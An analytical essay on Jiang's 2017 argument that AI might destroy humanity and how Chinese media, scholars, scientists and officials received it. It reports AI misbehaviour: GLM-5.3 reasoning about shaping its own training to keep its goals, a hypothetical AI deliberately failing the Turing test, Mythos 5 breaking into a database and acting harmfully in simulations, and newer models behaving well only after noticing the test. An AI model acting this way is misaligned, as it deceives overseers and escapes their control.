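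A hostile AI would need a goal that its developers did not give it, and concealment would matter most if it protected that goal from correction. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Apollo researchers Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that its actions might feed into training and so shape later models. A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals and act on them afterwards. The secretly rebellious AI in Jiang's argument would need this ability, but a loyal model can have it too, and GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that it was protecting the goals its developers intended. The researchers' best guess is that the habit grew out of training that rewards high scores, which encourages a model to think about how it will be graded.

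### Unemployment and unrest

Jiang's argument about jobs doesn't depend on AI rebelling or on a breakthrough. At the roundtable, he said that when the public worries about unemployment, AI experts usually answer that new technology destroys some jobs and creates others. The same experts say that AI will be able to do more than 90% of jobs, and Jiang asked whether that 90% included the new jobs.

The question points to a real gap in the standard answer. If an economy has 100 jobs, AI takes 90 of them, and AI can also do nine in ten of the new jobs, the economy must create 900 new jobs to employ the 90 people who lost theirs. The experts could reply that the new jobs will be different in kind, and that employers won't automate every job a machine could do, because some customers prefer people and some machines cost more than workers. Those replies may be correct, but the experts have to argue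 for them without relying on the history of looms and tractors, because those machines could do only a few kinds of work.

Jiang then said that mass unemployment must make society irreversibly unstable and could end in AI destroying humanity. A personnel manager in the audience said that her company's solar panel factory in Hangzhou had installed robotic arms and cut a workshop from more than 300 people to 80. Efficiency had risen, she said, but workers now missed more faults. Wei replied that factories in Zhejiang were short of labour, particularly around the Spring Festival, and that such pains might be unavoidable. According to Wenhui Bao's record, Jiang answered that people without work might live comfortably or create things, but might also use their unlimited time to build up grievances.

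This could happen, but it is not inevitable. In the early 1930s, about a quarter of American workers and an even larger share of German workers were unemployed. Democracy collapsed in Germany but survived in the United States, so much depends on how governments respond. Jiang also did not explain how unrest would lead to AI destroying people.

Jiang's practical advice was more modest. According to Wenhui Bao, he told the roundtable that local governments could consider industrial robots that improve how a factory makes its products, but should not encourage robots that only cut costs. Several local governments were then doing the opposite by subsidising the replacement of workers with machines. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have since made a related distinction, calling automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but raises productivity too little to create much demand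 for labour elsewhere. Officials would struggle to apply Jiang's rule, because the same robotic arm may both cut wage costs and improve welds.

The mass unemployment Jiang feared has not arrived. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China's official urban unemployment rate averaged 5.1% that year, almost the same as at the end of 2017. That rate does not count migrant workers who lose a factory job and return to their villages. It also varies widely by age, reaching 18.9% in August 2025 among people aged 16 to 24 who were not studying, although a property slump and record numbers of graduates also contributed. A study of Chinese households by the economists Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang found that workers more exposed to robots were less likely to have a job and earned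 less per hour, which supports Jiang's view of what happens to displaced workers.

Office and service work is now a better test of AI itself. In his lecture Wei cited a forecast, which he attributed to Hawking, that machines would take half of 750 occupations within twenty years, including customer service. He thought such jobs were more complex than the forecast allowed for. Nine years later, call centres are still large employers, with well over a million workers in the Philippines alone. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment had fallen among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. Jiang's 90% is still a claim about what AI might become able to do.

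### Merging with machines

Another audience member, who worked for an aerospace company, asked whether people and AI could evolve together instead of competing. Jiang rejected this as well. He said that once a brain is joined to a machine, somebody may be able to manipulate the person's thoughts. People's sense of who they are rests on memory, and implanted memory is among the first things advocates of merging discuss. Jiang argued that someone with implanted memories might no longer know who they were, so merging might be only a gentle way of eliminating humanity.

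The argument relies on a view close to John Locke's, that someone remains the same person over time by being conscious of their past. But false memories are common, and they seldom destroy anyone's identity. In the 1990s the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus persuaded about a quarter of the participants in a small experiment that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. They were wrong about one childhood event but otherwise unchanged. Jiang's conclusion requires far more of a person's memories to be replaced, enough to break the connection between their present and past.

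At the same event, Lin and Wei doubted that anyone could transfer a mind into a machine, since nobody knows how the brain produces consciousness. Tampering with memory doesn't require that knowledge. In 2013, neuroscientists at MIT made mice fear a place where nothing bad had happened to them by reactivating the brain cells that stored the memory of it while shocking the mice somewhere else. Human patients use implants to move cursors and produce speech, which is still far from implanting false memories. Manipulation is the more immediate of Jiang's two worries, but it depends on who controls the implant, and patients who control their own lose nothing by merging with a machine.

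### What fiction can and cannot show

Much of this comes from films. Like Jiang, Wei drew on them, basing his proposal to stop short of machine consciousness on two. In *I, Robot*, a company wants to destroy the one robot that has become self-aware and dreams. In *A.I.*, a robot boy who cannot age outlives his parents and sinks himself in the sea out of grief. In both films the moral problem arises from consciousness, and Wei adopted that assumption. The incidents of 2026 suggest that a limit on consciousness was a poor choice as the only safeguard, because Mythos 5 had clearly broken into a database, whether or not it was conscious.

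Fiction can reveal an assumption like that, and it can describe a possibility that engineers have overlooked, such as Jiang's rebel that fails its test. Researchers now look for something similar. But a story is not evidence of how probable its events are, because its author chose them for the sake of the story. Liu inferred from the gloomy endings in the *Nature* anthology that fear of AI was not groundless. But if science fiction writers have taken on the job of imagining bad futures, as Jiang said, they would write gloomy endings whether or not AI was dangerous.

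In *阐释的偏差* ("The Deviation of Hermeneutics"), the Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin (2022) argues that films actively mislead people about AI. Audiences need characters and cannot watch an algorithm, so film-makers turn AI into a person. This, he says, produces three errors: that AI typically looks human, that its computing power gives it a god's-eye view of what is best for everyone, and that it converses and sympathises with ease. He thinks these errors have spread to the news. Reporters marvelled at Sophia, a robot with a film star's face to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship, but said little about the ordinary speech software behind it. He also argues that campaigners against autonomous weapons imagine machines at war with humanity, although human commanders would still choose the area and the targets.

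Jiang avoids the first error, since his networked intelligence has no body. He partly makes the second, because he assumes that an AI in command of many computers would also know how to use them against people. Xu replies that calculation needs a framework of knowledge and values. In *I, Robot*, for example, the computer decides to sacrifice some people to save the rest based on a calculation that treats humans as consumers and omits what they produce. The idea that machines would conspire against the Turing test is open to a similar objection, since it assumes they would have the shared loyalties of a human resistance movement without explaining where those loyalties would come from.

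Xu's account of what AI cannot do has proved less accurate. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that the fluent talking program in the film *Her* was far beyond existing methods, but language models now talk fluently on almost any subject. He also maintained that no AI could exceed the present limit of human wisdom. At least for narrow tasks, this is hard to reconcile with his own example of AlphaGo, which improved by playing against itself and then beat the best human players. His distinction between recognising an emotion and having one still holds. But he could not imagine that any organisation would have a motive to develop an automatic weapon wholly outside human control. This is reassuring only if loss of control requires a motive, and in Anthropic's incidents a configuration error was enough to put a model on the open internet.

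### Whether to raise the tiger

Jiang takes his tiger cub from an old idiom about raising a tiger and suffering for it. He uses it to make a point about timing, not to describe how an AI would rebel, since a tiger is easy to give up only while it is a cub. Wei acknowledged in reply at the roundtable that while a risk is small or still controllable, researchers think more about whether the technology is feasible and how challenging it is. Jiang wanted them to think about stopping during that same period.

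The comparison to a tiger cub depends on knowing what AI will become. People know what cubs become because others have seen grown tigers, but nobody has seen a fully developed AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that follows from this kind of uncertainty. People can easily change a technology early on, but they cannot yet foresee its effects, and by the time they know the effects, the technology is hard to change. Jiang would resolve the dilemma by deciding early, based on a guess. The alternative is to develop AI and observe it, which has the advantage of showing whether the guess was right.

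Watching is the better policy if people can see the danger while they can still act on it. That condition would not hold if Jiang's conjecture about the Turing test were true, so the conjecture matters more to his case than its place as an aside in a debate suggests. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5. The company found the break-ins afterwards by searching its records, then built a simulation of the task that went wrong. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Developers did learn from a visible failure and reduce it, but the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so they may behave differently on real systems.

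More than a billion people now use AI, so society can no longer make the choice Jiang described in 2017, whether to keep the cub at all. Developers still face a smaller version of that choice each time they consider training a much stronger model. They know more than the cub's owner in Jiang's analogy did because they have watched the previous model, but a stronger model may also be better at hiding what its predecessor did openly.

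## How the argument was received in China

Few direct responses to Jiang are on record, mainly what Lin Longnian and Wei Hui told him on stage in 2017. Chinese newspapers and journals may contain others that are harder to trace. There is much more evidence about how people in China received the general worry that AI could destroy humanity. This evidence suggests how welcome an argument like Jiang's was, but not how many people had heard his.

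### The press

The Shanghai press covered Jiang's views at length. In a 2015 article in Wenhui Bao, Liu quoted him more than anyone else who was worried about AI. Liu sorted fears about AI into three levels: misuse and technical faults, a dependence on computers that leaves human life without purpose, and machines that turn on people, which Liu called the most frightening. Wenhui Bao asked in its headline whether AI was humanity's "Terminator". When *Science and Technology Review* reprinted the article, its editors changed the question to whether intelligent robots would surpass humans.

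Wenhui Bao billed the 2017 roundtable as a debate between humanists and scientists, but its main headline proposed a compromise of sprinting towards original work in AI while applying the ethical brakes. Neither idea came from Jiang, who had asked whether to develop AI at all. Lin and Wei had complained that Chinese researchers followed foreign work quickly but produced too little of their own, and Wei had used "brake" to mean stopping at machine consciousness. The editors used Jiang for warnings instead, borrowing his tiger for a section heading about why anyone would raise one until it ate people.

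*Science and Technology Review* surveyed the dispute that same month without naming him. Zhu Yehua (2017), in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Does AI Threaten Humanity? Two Poles of Opinion"), put Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking on the worried side and presented the investor Kai-Fu Lee as more moderate, concerned about economic imbalance and the global distribution of power. Most of those who offered reassurance were Chinese computer scientists. Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University thought AI that matched or exceeded humans was still very far off. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that workers in truly automated workplaces had changed roles instead of losing their jobs, because people still had to monitor the machines.

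Jiang's absence is weak evidence of his standing, because a one-page news survey has to leave most people out. The way the survey presented each side is more informative, since it would have left readers thinking that famous foreigners feared AI and Chinese experts corrected them. Jiang had asked that month whether machines would take the new jobs too. Wang's answer on jobs didn't address this question, because a machine might also do the work of monitoring machines.

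By 2023 the mood had changed. After Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, Wenhui Bao gave the subject a full page on 12 May. The reporter, Shen Qiusha (2023), wrote that Hinton now felt as Alfred Nobel and Einstein had in old age. Jiang had used Einstein in much the same way in the same newspaper six years earlier, but Shen does not mention him. She may have got the comparison elsewhere, since Einstein's regret is well known, and comparing AI to nuclear weapons was common by then. That summer Global Times ran a feature, *驯服AI,用技术对抗技术风险* ("Taming AI"), on whether to pause AI. It opened with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged correctly that a computer's warning of American missiles was false.

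Shen's main policy expert, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua, took the opposite view to Jiang's. Liang raised the Collingridge dilemma but said that people had always escaped it by adjusting as they went. His example was the car, which had brakes before it reached a mass market and airbags about a century after its invention. The example suits technologies that cause harm in small amounts. Many people died in cars before airbags, and engineers were able to learn from the crashes only because each one killed few people. Liang conceded that generative AI was arriving unusually fast.

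### Scholars

Jiang's proposal has a rival in Chinese Marxist philosophy. Yuan Wei of Sun Yat-sen University argues in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?", 2021) that AI can't rule humanity and that its risks come from the economic system in which people use it. Yuan was not replying to Jiang and does not cite him. The paper's examples of thinkers worried about AI are Hawking, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who wrote in 2018 that AI might bring the irreparable end of humanity, or at least of human history.

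Yuan first argues that AI lacks the capacity for practice, which Marxists hold sets humans apart from everything else. Practice is deliberate activity that changes both the world and the people who do it, and it requires purposes, invention and awareness of what one is doing. Yuan denies that AI has any of these. Yuan argues that AI executes instructions even when it appears to learn, because its designers fixed in advance how and what it could learn. To show that AI lacks awareness, Yuan cites John Searle's thought experiment of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook, without understanding any Chinese. Yuan concludes that AI is an improved machine, "machine 2.0", and that no machine can surpass people in every respect or rule them.

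Yuan's conclusion does not follow from the premises. Yuan assumes that anyone who fears AI must believe it is a kind of person, but a thing can be dangerous without purposes or understanding, as a virus is. The man in Searle's Chinese room could pass on an order to launch missiles without knowing what it meant. Yuan's claim that AI cannot invent anything is also out of date, as AI's olympiad proofs in 2025 show.

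The second step responds directly to Jiang's argument about jobs. Yuan agrees that AI could put large numbers of people out of work, and expects it to replace more workers than earlier machines did because it also does some mental labour. Yuan argues that under capitalism those workers become a surplus population while the owners take the gains, but that under socialism they gain free time. Yuan quotes Marx and Engels on a life of hunting in the morning, fishing in the afternoon and criticism after dinner. Jiang had thought that people with so much free time would have nothing to do but accumulate grievances. According to Wenhui Bao, he asked whether "our existing social system" and its ethics could bear a society in which most people did not work. He was answering a manager from a Hangzhou factory, so he was questioning China's own system.

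Yuan grants that socialism would not remove every risk, but considers the remaining ones small and controllable, and concludes that China has an unmatched institutional advantage and should seize the opportunity to develop AI. However, Yuan's own test is who owns the technology, and private or stock-market investors own much of China's AI industry. Yuan also blames capitalist rivalry for the danger of war with intelligent weapons, possibly combined with nuclear ones, and accepts that such a war could destroy humanity. But public ownership does not remove the pressure of a race. A socialist state that fears falling behind still has a reason to build AI, the same one Jiang conceded to Lin.

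Other scholars have reached conclusions closer to Jiang's, but from different sources. Wang and Zhang agree with him that people should not do everything science makes possible. They want to keep people useful, protect their natural instincts and prevent unequal access to technology from making society less fair. They look for guidance in Chinese tradition, including the principle that the Way should govern technique, whereas Jiang drew on Stephen Hawking and Hollywood films.

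### Scientists

Some of the strongest Chinese support for slowing AI has come from people who build or study it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Zeng Yi, who signed it, told Shen in an interview on the same page as her article on Hinton that the newest models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were rushing to deploy them while few discussed how to prevent harm. He thought a six-month pause was necessary but too short to think through the risks and guard against them.

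Zeng's reasoning resembles Jiang's advice to think before deciding to keep the tiger, but Zeng wanted only a temporary halt to one class of systems so that development could continue more safely, with laws, testing and technical safeguards. He said people had "no choice" but to make that work. His grounds also differed from Jiang's. He thought the systems of 2023 were only information processors that looked intelligent, and he worried about fake content destroying trust and people handing decisions to a tool that could not bear responsibility for them, rather than about AI rebelling. Even this more modest request failed, as the leading companies carried on. Hinton, though alarmed about AI, called the idea of stopping its development naive.

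Zeng spoke as a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and a member of a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts that began in Britain in October 2023, have even more authority. Their conveners include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. In their first statement, participants asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governments to require registration of the most capable models.

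The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines. No AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Another red line forbids systems that can keep misleading their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the others. This resembles Jiang's machine that fails the Turing test on purpose, though it is a more sober concern. The participants also recalled that scientists and governments had cooperated during the Cold War to avert a thermonuclear catastrophe. They took from nuclear history a lesson about cooperating with the other side, rather than Jiang's lesson about building reluctantly.

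The red lines are closer to stopping at the source than Zeng's pause is, because they rule out certain abilities before anyone can use them, though they leave developers free to build everything else. They are also easier to apply than Jiang's proposal, because engineers can test whether a model can copy itself, while his proposal depends on whether people need a technology, which nobody can test.

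Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, which worked with the organisers of the 2024 meeting. He accepts more of Jiang's premises than Wei or Lin did in 2017 but still rejects the conclusion. In June 2026 he told reporters that AI that improves itself is "feasible but uncontrollable", according to Zhidongxi's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), yet he opposed exaggerating the danger. He reasoned that AI needs electricity and people need food, so the two might coexist rationally. This reassurance is weak, because people need electricity too, and power stations and data centres take land and water that farms could use. Huang also expected robots to match people at everyday work within two or three years, which would make Jiang's question about jobs urgent.

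Views like Huang's probably reach more people than Jiang's, since Jiang is at a disadvantage as a historian of science who argues from films. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* responds to the suspicion that statements like Huang's are propaganda aimed at foreigners. It argues that they have mainly influenced opinion within China, where they are among the most prominent and authoritative views an interested layperson will encounter.

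### Officials

The claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons reached senior Chinese lawmakers in the autumn of 2018, when Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most of China's national laws. In DigiChina's translation, published that November, Tan contrasted an "angel camp", which expects AI to bring a fourth industrial revolution, with a "devil camp", which thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and liable to start a third world war.

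Tan named nobody in the second camp. Both of its opinions match remarks by Musk, who compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2014 and said in 2017 that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. Tan may not have been thinking of Jiang at all. The only document Tan cited with the claim was a report by 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, on the malicious use of AI. That report is about what people might do with AI, so Tan told the legislators about the most extreme fear while citing evidence for a milder one.

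He concluded that China should develop AI fast and regulate it properly. He listed the belief that robots would enslave humanity within 30 years among the public's misconceptions and wanted scientists to dispel the panic. He told the legislators that Chinese law on AI lagged behind, and that safe and controllable development had to come first if the country was to enjoy the benefits. But he ended by urging the country to "run at top speed". He took the history of AI to show, among other things, that support for innovation should include tolerating failure. That is sensible when a failed project loses only money, but Jiang's argument is about a failure too serious to tolerate.

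Later regulation dealt mostly with AI already in use. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Liang told Shen that they required reliable training data, disclosure that content came from AI, and liability for harm. The government has since also treated AI as a matter of arms control. Jiang Tianjiao (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, notes that China's arms control white paper of 27 November 2025 was the first with a chapter on emerging fields such as outer space, cyberspace and AI. Including AI and nuclear weapons in the same document implies that both need international rules, but does not rank one above the other.

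As China prepared to draft an AI law, some scholars worried that fear would shape it. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, describes a new public anxiety about AI, including the fear that it will come to dominate people, and criticises calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation. The essay traces many of the risks to a mismatch between a system's power and the intelligence it has to guide that power, and argues that the law should match both to the task. A system with more power than intelligence would be given narrower duties, though Jiang would question whether anyone can be sure how intelligent it is.

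On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

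The fear that Tan had told legislators to dispel eight years earlier was now appearing in a party journal. Jiang should not be credited with the change on the basis of a shared fear, because officials could have taken it from Hinton, from Zeng or from the behaviour of the models themselves. Evidence of his influence would be a citation of his work or a role for him in drafting policy. The remedy also differs from his. Standards for a system's whole life cycle can apply while developers are still training it, earlier than rules for services already on sale, but they presuppose that somebody will build it.
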